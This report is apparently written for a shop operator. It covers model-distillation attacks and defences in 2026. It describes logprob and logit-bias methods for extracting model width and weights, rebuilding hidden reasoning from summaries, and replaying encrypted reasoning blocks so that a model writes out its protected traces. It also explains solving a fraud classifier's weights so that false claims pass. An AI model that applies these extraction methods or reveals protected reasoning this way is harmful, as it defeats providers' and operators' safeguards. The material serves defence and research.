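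In the same month, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported a smaller campaign of over 100,000 prompts that tried to make Google's Gemini model write out its full reasoning, which Google normally summarises for users. Based on the range of questions, Google thought the sender wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says it recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning traces, so the number of prompts shows how large the attempt was but is weak evidence of what the sender obtained.

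Google didn't name the sender. It blames such attempts on researchers and private companies around the world, and gives the example of a competitor that copies a custom model for financial analysis to build its own product. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that John Hultquist, a security head at Google, also warned that smaller companies running their own models face the same risk. The fictional shop's situation is closer to these examples than to Anthropic's.

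### The American agencies' attributions

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The advisory accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies recommend ways to detect such campaigns and alter responses to suspected distillers. For most of the companies, they also list the models they believe the company distilled and the skills it wanted.

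The list for DeepSeek contains a dating error. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled twelve models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but two of the twelve were released after that period. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. Neither could have helped train R1, which the agencies date to early 2025. Of the twelve, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and possibly an entry called "GPT-4 Mini" were available before R1.

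DeepSeek released updated versions of both R1 and V3 later in 2025, and the agencies may have meant those. If so, their end date is wrong and their statement about R1 needs a version number. Because of the mistake, the list can't support a claim that a particular American model produced R1. The mistake doesn't rule out collection by DeepSeek, whose traffic Anthropic had separately reported.

Moonshot's list has a different weakness. It includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to download and use. A company that trains on that model's outputs hasn't taken the kind of capabilities the agencies describe as "restricted" or "proprietary".

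The agencies say that Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic introduced Fable 5 in June 2026, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. That left about five weeks, which would be enough to collect responses and use them in the last stages of training, but Moonshot must have done most of the work on so large a model before Fable 5 came out.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it excludes the data that DeepSeek obtained by distillation. Anthropic counted 150,000 exchanges between DeepSeek and Claude. At 2,000 tokens per exchange and $20 per million tokens, these would have cost roughly $6,000, about a thousandth of the published figure. DeepSeek may have collected much more from other providers, but it would have had to spend hundreds of times as much on outputs to change the total much. The agencies'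 claim is stronger if they mean the cost to DeepSeek of producing equally good data by itself.

China's government rejected the advisory. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning told the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to its own technology, according to National Herald's *US-China AI race heats up over alleged model ‘distillation’*. The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including in the US, and threatened countermeasures. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, says the advisory provided no evidence. The six companies did not immediately respond when Bloomberg asked for comment, Shepard (2026) reported in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*.

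### Whether distillation is theft

Everyone in the dispute accepts that distillation can be legitimate. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls it cost-effective. Anthropic says AI companies routinely distil their own models to give customers cheaper versions. Reuters notes that distillation is not illegal. The American companies' strongest claim is contractual, since OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their outputs to build competing models.

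Critics responded to Anthropic's announcement by pointing to how it had obtained its own training data. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, to authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. OpenAI faced twelve copyright cases in New York. American companies have also trained on each other's outputs. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had used OpenAI's outputs for training.

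In 2023, long before this dispute, Anthropic told the US Copyright Office that training on copyrighted works is "fair use" because it analyses statistical relationships between words, transforms the material, and doesn't prevent the sale of the originals. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that the magazine asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how the Chinese developers' conduct differed from their own, and that none had replied by publication.

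The fair-use argument also helps the Chinese developers, since a student model learns statistical relationships from text too. Anthropic could reply that a rival model competes directly with Claude, but authors make a similar complaint about AI-generated books. Its objection to fraudulent accounts is stronger, because opening thousands of accounts under false pretences is wrong whoever owns the answers. Anthropic also argues that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks. That is a reason for governments to care about distillation, but it doesn't make the copying theft.

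If the shop wants to object when a rival trains on its agent's replies, it should forbid this in the terms its customers accept. It should also check its supplier's terms before training a cheaper model on those replies itself, because the supplier may regard this as distilling its own model.

### How much the outputs helped

Counts of exchanges show that somebody collected outputs. To measure how much those outputs improved a model, a researcher would need to compare versions trained with and without them. *AgentTune* includes such a comparison, but only because its developers controlled both teacher and student. The American agencies infer from the "sheer scale" of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' development. But scale shows only what a company thought worth collecting, and the company may have been wrong or may have filtered out most of the outputs.

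Kimi K3's answers are good evidence that its training data contained text from Claude, but they don't show how that text got there or what K3 gained from it. Soon after K3's release, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused its developer, Moonshot, of distilling Fable. The Insider's Russian-language article *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, in which K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. That text could have come from a distillation campaign or from the many web pages that quote Claude.

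Other researchers objected that there was no evidence for the American claims, and some credited K3's technical innovations, as Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. In July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. By 30 September, OpenAI had accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

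The Insider reports that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several benchmarks, including programming. But British and American government institutes found that it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. One would expect this pattern if K3 had learned from teacher models that answer programming questions freely but refuse to write cyberattacks. One would also expect it if Moonshot had worked harder on programming, so the results can't show which explanation is right.

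American officials describe the benefit in different ways. In an April 2026 memorandum, Kratsios said that the copies did not have the full capabilities of the originals but sold for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Another official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, telling Reuters that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also mattered, but neither they nor the officials offered a measurement.

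The shop would face the same difficulty after catching its rival. It could use its logs to prove that one account collected 10,000 replies, but only the rival would know how well its own agent handled returns before being trained on those replies.

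## Removing token probabilities and other numerical outputs

A rival can train a student model on text alone, but some endpoints also return numbers that make training easier. Logprobs (log probabilities) are among the most useful. They are the natural logarithms of the probabilities a model gave to its tokens. A token with a probability of 1 has a logprob of 0, and less likely tokens have negative logprobs. Logprobs reveal how a model chooses its words and can also reveal part of how its developer built it.

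### From hidden vector to logits

Before choosing each token, a language model condenses what it has read into a hidden vector h, a list of d numbers. The number d is the model's width. The model then needs a logit for each of the V tokens in its vocabulary, and it gets them by multiplying h by a matrix W with V rows and d columns:

ℓ = Wh

Each token's logit is a weighted sum of the same d numbers, and the weights are in that token's row of W. V is usually much larger than d. In Meta's LLaMA models, V is 32,000 and d is between 4,096 and 8,192.

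Suppose a toy model has five tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers. Three prompts produce three hidden vectors, and each gives a list of five logits:

| Token | Row of W | h = (3, 1) | h = (1, 2) | h = (4, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| no | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| refund | (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| voucher | (1, −1) | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| boots | (2, 1) | 7 | 4 | 11 |

The logit for "refund" is always the sum of the logits for "yes" and "no", and the last two logits are also fixed combinations of those two, so the list of five logits stays on a two-dimensional plane whatever the prompt. In a full-sized model, every list of logits is a weighted sum of the d columns of W, so all the lists lie in a space of at most d dimensions.

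A collector can count those dimensions without seeing W or h. He puts the lists side by side in a matrix and computes its singular values, which measure how far the lists extend in each of several perpendicular directions. For the three lists above, the singular values are 17.3, 2.4 and 0. Two are nonzero, so the model's width is two. He needs more than d lists, because with only two lists in this example, he couldn't tell whether a third would add a new direction. In a real model, rounding errors leave the surplus values slightly above zero, so he looks for a sudden drop in the singular values.

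Most APIs that return numbers return logprobs instead of logits:

log pᵢ = ℓᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

This subtracts the same amount from every logit in a list. The collector can cancel it by subtracting each list's average from its entries, and the results still lie in at most d dimensions.

### What two groups recovered in 2024

Two research groups used this algebra on commercial models in early 2024. The APIs they studied returned logprobs for only a few top tokens, but customers could set a logit bias, a number that the provider adds to a chosen token's logit. OpenAI lets customers set it between −100, which usually blocks a token, and 100, which nearly forces it. A customer could use a large bias to push unlikely tokens into the top five, then read their logprobs and subtract the bias. The customer could rebuild the whole list by working through the vocabulary this way.

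Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, tested five OpenAI models with the company's permission:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
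| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Finding the width took fewer than 2 million queries for ada and fewer than 40 million for each gpt-3.5 model. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the team not to publish the two for the gpt-3.5 models. The team extracted W only from ada and babbage, then deleted the data.

Even for those two models, the team recovered W only up to multiplication by an unknown d × d matrix, since a matching change to h would leave every logit the same. W is also only the last layer, and the team saw no obvious way to recover the layer before it and no immediate practical consequence of knowing W. Nobody can run a copy of ada from its last layer alone, so the rival shop would learn more about returns by spending the $4 on replies.

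For *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta collected nearly 6,000 lists from another version of gpt-3.5-turbo, at an estimated cost of under $1,000. The singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. The researchers guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers often choose powers of two and faulty responses can only push the estimate up. The guess is plausible, but it assumes that about 500 responses were faulty, and there was no published figure to check it against. Their inference that the model had around 7 billion active parameters is weaker, because width alone doesn't determine a model's size.

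### How providers responded

Carlini's team warned the affected companies in December 2023. According to the team's blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Google changed its API after the standard 90 days and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited requests that combined logprobs with logit bias. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that a bias still affected which token the model chose but no longer changed the logprobs. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so the attack didn't work on Claude.

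Extraction took more queries after the changes but was still possible. A customer can raise a token's bias until the model outputs it, and the bias required shows how far the token's logit was below the top token's. In Carlini's tests, the best method of this kind needed 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when the API also returned logprobs.

Logit bias can leak even more than those tests suggested. Adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability, so in exact arithmetic an outsider could not discover that amount. But computers store numbers with limited precision, and the gaps between the numbers they can store double at each power of two. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, compare two tokens with logits of 30 and 28 to the same tokens with logits of 29.875 and 27.875. Both pairs give the same probabilities, but a chosen bias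 can push the logits past 32, where the two pairs round differently and the model picks a different token for each.

With this method, Chen and Gong can recover two original logits exactly in at most 52 requests. It worked on all 128 test inputs in each of three open-source programs for running models (vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp). The guarantee depends on the logits staying the same between requests, but Finlayson's group found that OpenAI's API gave varying outputs for the same request. An operator that runs its own model can't count on such variation, but it can use Chen and Gong's fix of subtracting the largest logit from all the others before adding any bias. If its customers only need to ban certain words, the operator can replace logit bias with a list of blocked tokens, as Carlini and colleagues suggest.

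### What else probabilities give a collector

Width is of little use to a rival shop, but probabilities also help to train a student. Suppose a customer asks whether she can return boots she has worn once. The shop's model gives "No" a probability of 55 per cent, "Yes" 40 per cent and "Perhaps" 5 per cent, and the reply begins with "No". A student trained on the text learns "No" as if the case were clear. A student trained on the probabilities learns that it was close, because the training software can use all of them:

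L = −Σᵥ q(v) log p(v)

Here q(v) is the probability the teacher gave token v, and p(v) is the probability the student gives it. The student would need answers to many similar questions to learn the same thing from text alone.

Probabilities can also help someone test whether a text was in the training data, a test researchers call membership inference. A model tends to give higher probabilities to passages it trained on, so the tester compares a passage's logprobs with those of similar passages that the model can't have seen. If the shop had trained its agent on customers' emails, someone with a copy of one could test whether it was included. The result is only statistical, since a model also gives high probabilities to clichés. The tester needs logprobs for text he supplies, an option OpenAI removed from its API in 2023.

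Logits contain some information about the input. Finlayson and colleagues point out that full outputs can help reconstruct a hidden prompt, which would expose the shop's voucher rule. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that software trained on only the top 20 logits could predict attributes of an input that nobody had asked the model about. The software did better than chance with as few as 100 examples.

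### Choosing what to return

An operator has five main options:

| Option | What it stops | What repeated queries can rebuild | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No probabilities | Reading the model's ranking of alternatives | Rough odds of the common tokens | Developers who measure confidence, and researchers |
| Top few only | Reading the full list | The rest of the list, if a logit bias changes the returned values | Researchers who need the full list |
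| Rounding | Tests that depend on exact digits | Most of what the exact values would reveal | Few people, if the rounding is light |
| Added noise | Measuring the width, if the noise is well designed | The original values, if the noise changes with each request | Anyone who needs accurate probabilities |
| Approved users only | Collection by strangers | Everything, if an approved user breaks the terms | Small developers and independent researchers |

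Removing token probabilities works well because estimating them from replies takes so many requests. If an agent chooses its words partly at random, a collector can ask the same question n times and count how often each reply appears. The estimate of a probability p has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). For a reply with a probability of 70 per cent, 100 requests give an error of 4.6 percentage points, and reducing it to 0.46 takes 10,000. Seeing a one-in-a-million token once would take about a million requests. If the agent always picks the most probable token, the collector learns nothing by repeating the question.

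Returning only the top few token probabilities still gives a student model the alternatives that matter most. Even 20 values can reveal technical details about the model that produced them. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues used a single response to work out which number format a model computed in. They found that GPT-4 used a 32-bit format and GPT-4o used a 16-bit one. The method looks for values that the format can represent exactly, so rounding the logprobs would probably defeat it.

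Rounding does little against the other methods. By Weyl's inequality, errors can't move a singular value by more than the overall size of the error matrix, so a large drop between singular values remains when the errors are small. *When Do PEFT Adaptations Leak Structure?* (2026) examined services that add a small set of trained weights to a public model, as the shop might do to teach an open model its returns policy. Rounding the scores or returning fewer of them barely changed how much they revealed about the type and size of the addition. Returning only the final label reduced this signal to chance but lowered the service's measured usefulness by 0.167.

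Noise has to be much larger than rounding error to hide the model's width. Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, found that adding the same noise to every response failed. So did adding fresh noise to each response, because a collector could average it out by repeating a request about 40 times. They recommend computing the noise from the prompt's hidden vector with a secret key, so that repeating a prompt returns the same noise.

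The simplest version of this defence cut the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 57.8 per cent to between 44.8 and 55.3 per cent on a general knowledge test. A second version, which reshapes the logits before adding noise, kept accuracy at 56.6 per cent and withstood every attack the team tried. But it did so by largely preserving the order of the top tokens, which a student model can still learn from. It also heavily distorts the probabilities, so honest users would lose more than a distiller would.

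Those users often want probabilities for calibration, which means checking that answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right about 80 per cent of the time. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one developer wanted logprobs to judge how far to trust a model's classification labels. Google's guide to logprobs, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, tells developers to read a logprob near 0 as high confidence.

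Removing token probabilities takes away one way for researchers to check on providers. Finlayson and colleagues showed that the space a model's numerical outputs occupy can be used to identify the model. Customers could use this to detect an unannounced update, or a company selling someone else's open model as its own. Finlayson and colleagues therefore saw this information leak as a feature worth keeping. Giving approved researchers access would preserve some of this benefit, but a provider that chooses its own auditors can reject those likely to cause it trouble.

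The shop's customers have no use for token probabilities, so it should return none.

### Which APIs return probabilities in 2026

The leading providers have moved towards returning fewer probabilities, though their documentation doesn't always make this clear. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a March 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum, developers tested GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off. All the models returned logprobs for the chosen token. Requests for two or more alternatives worked on GPT-5.1 but caused server errors on the newer models, although GPT-5.4 later returned 20. For models that reason before answering, the thread quotes an error message that logprobs are not supported.

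According to OpenAI's *model guidance*, developers can't turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so neither should return logprobs if the same rule applies. EvoLink, which sells access to models, lists logprobs among the settings that Astra rejects. Developers can turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and an operator can send a single request to find out whether they return logprobs.

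Google has stopped returning token log probabilities (logprobs) for its Gemini 3 models. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a fault and was told it was intended. J_Kvt could still get logprobs from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but another user reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that they had stopped working on 2.5 as well. Google has also set a daily limit on logprobs requests, which a developer in *Get logprobs at output token level* reached after three requests.

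Companies that host open models share token probabilities more freely. The reference pages of LangChain, a library for building agents, include a logprobs option for two such hosts, Fireworks and Together. Hiding the probabilities of an unmodified open model would achieve little, since anyone can download the model and compute them. But the shop does need to protect the probabilities of a model it has trained further.

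Whichever model the shop uses, its server should accept only the settings the shop has chosen to support. If the server forwards every setting in a customer's request to the model, a collector can turn on logprobs or logit bias even if the shop's app never uses them.

### Scores that agents add

Agents often return numbers of their own, such as retrieval scores, and similar algebra applies to them. A retrieval store usually represents each document as a vector x and each question as a vector q, and ranks documents by a similarity score such as x · q, the sum of the products of their matching entries. If the shop uses a public model to make these vectors, a collector can compute q for his own questions, so each score gives him one equation about x. If the vectors have two numbers each, and a document scores 0.6 for the question (1, 0) and 0.8 for (0, 1), he can work out that x is (0.6, 0.8).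 A vector of 768 numbers takes 768 suitable questions, provided he can tell that the scores all belong to the same document.

The collector can compare guessed sentences with the document's vector without sending the shop another request. A score can also reveal that a document exists. If a question about customers who threaten legal action scores 0.93, the shop probably has a policy on them, even if the agent refuses to quote it.

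Confidence values can reveal a decision rule. Suppose the shop estimates the probability p that a refund claim is fraudulent from the order's value, the days since delivery, the customer's earlier refunds and the age of the account. A logistic regression, a common model for this purpose, computes:

log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + b

A collector who controls the four inputs and sees p exactly can solve for the four weights and b with only five suitable queries. He could then work out which false claims would pass. If the agent returned only "approved" or "sent to staff", he would have to search for the boundary between them, which takes many more queries and leaves a more noticeable pattern in the logs.

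The shop can use most of these scores on its server without returning them. When no document scores above the threshold, the agent can say that it couldn't find a relevant policy. When it recommends boots, the customer needs the order of the results but not the ranking scores. The shop can record the raw values in the diagnostic records for developers.

Some users, such as staff deciding whether to check an answer, need to know how reliable it is. The shop can replace the number with a label of "high" or "low" confidence, after testing that answers marked "high" are usually right. A collector can still look for the point where the label changes, so the shop should show it only to the staff who use it.

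## Keeping the model's reasoning out of the response

Token probabilities show a student model how confident its teacher was in each word. A reasoning trace shows how the teacher reached its answer.

Suppose a customer buys boots for $80 and socks for $20, with 10 per cent off orders of at least $90. She returns the socks and asks how much she will get back. The shop's agent correctly answers $10. The boots alone don't qualify for the discount, so she owes the full $80 for them out of the $90 she paid. Without this working, the answer looks wrong because the socks cost her $18 after the discount.

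A student model trained on only the question and answer has all the facts, but it has to infer the method. If the collector also has the reasoning trace, training teaches the student to predict each step before the answer. A 10-token answer provides ten predictions to correct, and a 300-token trace adds 300 more. The student also learns to write out its own working, which helps it with other orders at other prices.

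OpenAI's November 2026 post *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that reasoning traces can contain information the final answer leaves out. Anthropic calls transcripts of Claude's reasoning the most valuable data for distillers, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Both companies have a commercial interest in secrecy, but the distillers' behaviour suggests that they do value traces. In February, Anthropic said that Moonshot had moved from general collection to trying to reconstruct Claude's traces. It also said that DeepSeek had asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out step by step.

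Removing the reasoning trace from a response doesn't stop a collector from asking the model to write a new explanation of its answer. DeepSeek's method does this, so it doesn't need access to the hidden trace. The explanation may differ from the reasoning that produced the answer, but a student model can still learn from it.

### OpenAI's transfer study

OpenAI tested how much exact traces add to what users can already see. It started every training run from the same pretrained student. In the baseline, the student learned from the teacher's final responses, reasoning summaries and tool interactions, while in the other condition it had access to the teacher's exact traces.

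The teacher's tasks were coding and defensive cybersecurity, and OpenAI measured how much cyber capability the student gained. A student that learns to find flaws in order to fix them may also get better at exploiting them. The teacher can't prevent this by refusing to help with attacks, because the student learns from the requests the teacher accepts.

The student first learned to imitate the teacher's text through supervised fine-tuning. It then attempted problems repeatedly during reinforcement learning, and the software reinforced the attempts that succeeded.

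The Spanish news site OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that the student trained on exact traces usually did better after fine-tuning. After the additional training, it stayed ahead only when it could use the most computation OpenAI tested. With less computation, the student trained on visible outputs did better. O'Shei's (2026) blog post *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* reports that exact traces gave better results after both stages, but leaves out the opposite result at lower computation.

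OpenAI says the results suggest that protecting reasoning can limit the transfer of cyberattack skills, but they support this only for a collector who can use the most computation. The study also can't show what a provider would gain by hiding everything except the answer, because even the baseline student saw summaries. OpenAI ran the study internally and has a commercial stake in the question, so the result needs outside confirmation.

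### Rebuilding traces from summaries

In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, outside researchers Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) tested whether summaries protect a model's reasoning. They gave answers and summaries to a weak model, which they call an expander, and had it write plausible full traces. They then trained a student model on those traces.

The shop's refund shows why this can work. Suppose the endpoint returns the $10 answer and a summary showing that the agent checked whether the remaining order still qualified for the discount. A weak model might not have made that check on its own, but with the hint it can fill in the arithmetic. The rebuilt trace doesn't have to match the original, as long as a model trained on it learns a method that works.

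In the team's main comparison, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was the teacher and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was the student. The teacher was open, so the researchers could train one student on its full traces and another on the rebuilt ones. After imitation alone, the student with rebuilt traces did worse. After reinforcement learning, the two performed essentially the same on two sets of difficult maths problems, and both beat a student that had reinforcement learning without any distillation.

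The reason lies in how reinforcement learning uses a student's attempts. If a student solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A student model with a 0.01 per cent chance of success per attempt has about a 1 per cent chance of finding a correct solution in 100 attempts, so the training software will usually have nothing to reinforce. If imitating rough traces raises the chance per attempt to 1 per cent, the chance over 100 attempts rises to 63 per cent. The student still fails almost every attempt, so a test at this stage would make the traces look nearly worthless. But reinforcement learning now has correct solutions to reinforce, and it can make them common.

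Javaheri and colleagues repeated the experiment on three commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6, using the summaries their APIs return. For Claude and GPT-5 mini, they also extracted the hidden traces for comparison. After reinforcement learning, students trained on the rebuilt traces again performed about as well as those trained on the real ones.

All the students had at most 3 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for large models, although OpenAI's study also found that reinforcement learning removed much of the advantage of exact traces. All the tests were in mathematics, where software can check answers. The rebuilt traces also sometimes made students lose more of their ability to solve easier problems.

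The need for checkable answers matters more to the shop. Without them, a rival would have trouble deciding which of its student model's attempts to reinforce. It could judge the attempts against the shop's replies, but it would then have to collect a reply for every practice question.

Removing the summaries would make rebuilding the reasoning harder but wouldn't prevent it. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) describes a model trained to generate detailed traces from questions and answers, with or without summaries. On tests of maths, science and coding, student models trained on these traces did better than those trained on substitute traces or on answers and summaries.

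A provider could go further and remove steps from the answers themselves. But Javaheri and colleagues point out that a mathematician who asks for a proof needs every step, and so does a collector. They see more promise in refusing whole topics. Anthropic prevents Claude Fable 5 from answering cybersecurity queries, and reports that this stopped a rival's attempt to distil the model's cyber skills. A retailer's support agent can likewise refuse to write software, because customers don't need that to return a purchase.

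### Full trace, summary or nothing

For the returned socks, the shop's three choices might look like this:

| Choice | Reasoning in the response | What a collector gains | What an honest user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | "She paid $90. The boots alone are $80, below the discount limit, so refund $10. Staff note mentions an earlier claim. Offer a voucher first." | The method, the voucher rule and a confidential note | Nothing |
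| Summary | "Checked the discount and calculated the refund." | A hint from which to rebuild the method | The details needed to find a mistake |
| Nothing | None | Only what the answer contains | Any view of how the agent reached the answer |

Showing the full trace is the worst choice for this agent, even if nobody wants to copy it. The trace can repeat anything the model has read, including the system prompt, tool results and, if a lookup returned too much, other customers' details. Summaries reduce this risk. Javaheri and colleagues, who are otherwise sceptical of summaries, note that they reportedly keep passwords and API keys from leaking, and that they force a collector to do extra processing.

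A summary of the model's reasoning trace needs the same checks as an answer, because it may mention the staff note if the trace contains it. The shop gains little from showing a summary, since customers want to know why the refund is $10 and the agent can say in the answer, "Your remaining order no longer qualifies for the discount." That sentence reveals part of the method, but a shop has to explain its refunds anyway.

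A company that sells a general model to developers faces a different tradeoff, because its customers build agents that run for hours and need some way to follow the work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all chose to provide summaries of the reasoning for the models that Javaheri and colleagues tested.

### Why clients hold encrypted traces

The shop rents its model from an AI company, which hides the reasoning trace from its clients, including the shop's server. This causes a problem whenever the agent uses a tool.

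A model can use its reasoning from an earlier request only if the later request includes it or the provider has stored it. When the shop's agent needs to look up an order, the model stops and returns a tool call. The shop's server runs the lookup, then sends the model a second request containing the conversation and the order record. Without its earlier reasoning, the model would have to work out again why it requested the record, which would use more tokens and might lead to a different plan.

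OpenAI gives the trace to the client as an encrypted block, and the client sends the block back with each request, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* explains. OpenAI then doesn't have to store the trace between requests. The client, here the shop's server, can't read the block. When the block returns, OpenAI's system decrypts it and the model continues from where it stopped.

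Encryption hides the trace from the person holding the encrypted block, but the model still has to read it. Collectors exploited this by copying a block into another conversation and getting the model there to write out the contents. The provider's system decrypted the block, so the collectors never had to break the encryption. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) shows that the method worked on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, with a weaker model from the same provider writing out a stronger model's reasoning.

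A provider can prevent such replays by attaching to each block a protected record of the organisation, the model and the preceding messages, and refusing to decrypt the block if any of them has changed. Checking the messages matters because a collector could otherwise rewrite the conversation to present the trace to the model as harmless to repeat.

OpenAI has had to fix a flaw through which someone holding another user's encrypted reasoning could recover its contents, so the shop should also protect the blocks. It should keep them on its server, never send them to customers' phones, and remove them from any logs it shares with outside developers.

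### The July 2026 campaign against OpenAI

On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* disclosed that operators had tried to extract its models' protected reasoning, including by replaying encrypted traces. The activity began on 1 July at a low volume. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw more than 4,000 users send 16,000 requests that fitted an extraction pattern. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, OpenAI investigated further and found related prompts across a cluster of more than 15,000 users, which it says it had fully disrupted by 28 July.

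OpenAI said the 16,000 requests were "not necessarily successful". It gave no success rate and did not say which models the operators targeted. If every request had worked, the operators would have collected more examples in two days than the 10,750 that the Shanghai researchers used to train their Qwen model. If one in a hundred had worked, they would have had 160 traces, which is very little for training a large model.

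OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to individuals associated with Moonshot. It said it was unclear whether all the operators belonged to a single actor, and it didn't say how many users had links to Moonshot. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI cited no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to share more "for security reasons".

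Anthropic had already made a similar accusation in a September report, which Tom's Hardware describes. Anthropic said that Moonshot had relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days through a proxy network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. It also said that Moonshot had saved Claude's encrypted reasoning and got Claude to turn it back into text in new sessions. OpenAI's attribution is more plausible because both companies describe the same method and name the same developer. But both compete with Moonshot, and outside researchers also discovered the method, so its use alone doesn't show that Moonshot was responsible. Moonshot denied in July that distillation had produced Kimi K3.

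OpenAI banned or restricted fraudulent accounts, tightened its sign-up controls, and closed the replay route. It also began checking streamed output and holding back text that might expose reasoning. It strengthened the separation of hidden reasoning between users, workspaces, organisations and model families, so a block from one is harder to use in another.

OpenAI said that attacks through tool outputs required more checks, and that its next step was to give models hosted by its partners the same protections as its own products. An operator that uses a model through a cloud reseller should therefore ask which protections apply there.

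OpenAI described further measures for GPT-6.2 Astra, and reports that attacks in an internal test succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time, down from 54.0 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. According to O'Shei, software now scans the arguments of tool calls before they reach the client, because a model could write its reasoning into an argument that the client can read. The API also drops the reasoning that follows any message a developer has edited, so an honest developer who corrects an old message loses that reasoning too.

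### Anthropic's defences of October 2026

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), a post dated 12 October, cites "early evidence" that new methods had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 per cent. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, a French report, and The Tribune describe the methods. Each one makes something harder for honest developers as well:

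| Defence | What it makes harder for a collector | Possible cost to an honest developer |
|---|---|---|
| Older models can't read traces from newer ones | Getting a less protected model to write out a trace | An older model can't continue a task with a newer model's reasoning |
| Only the organisation that made the request can use a Claude Sonnet 5.5 trace | Pooling traces from accounts in different organisations | A task can't move to another organisation with its reasoning |
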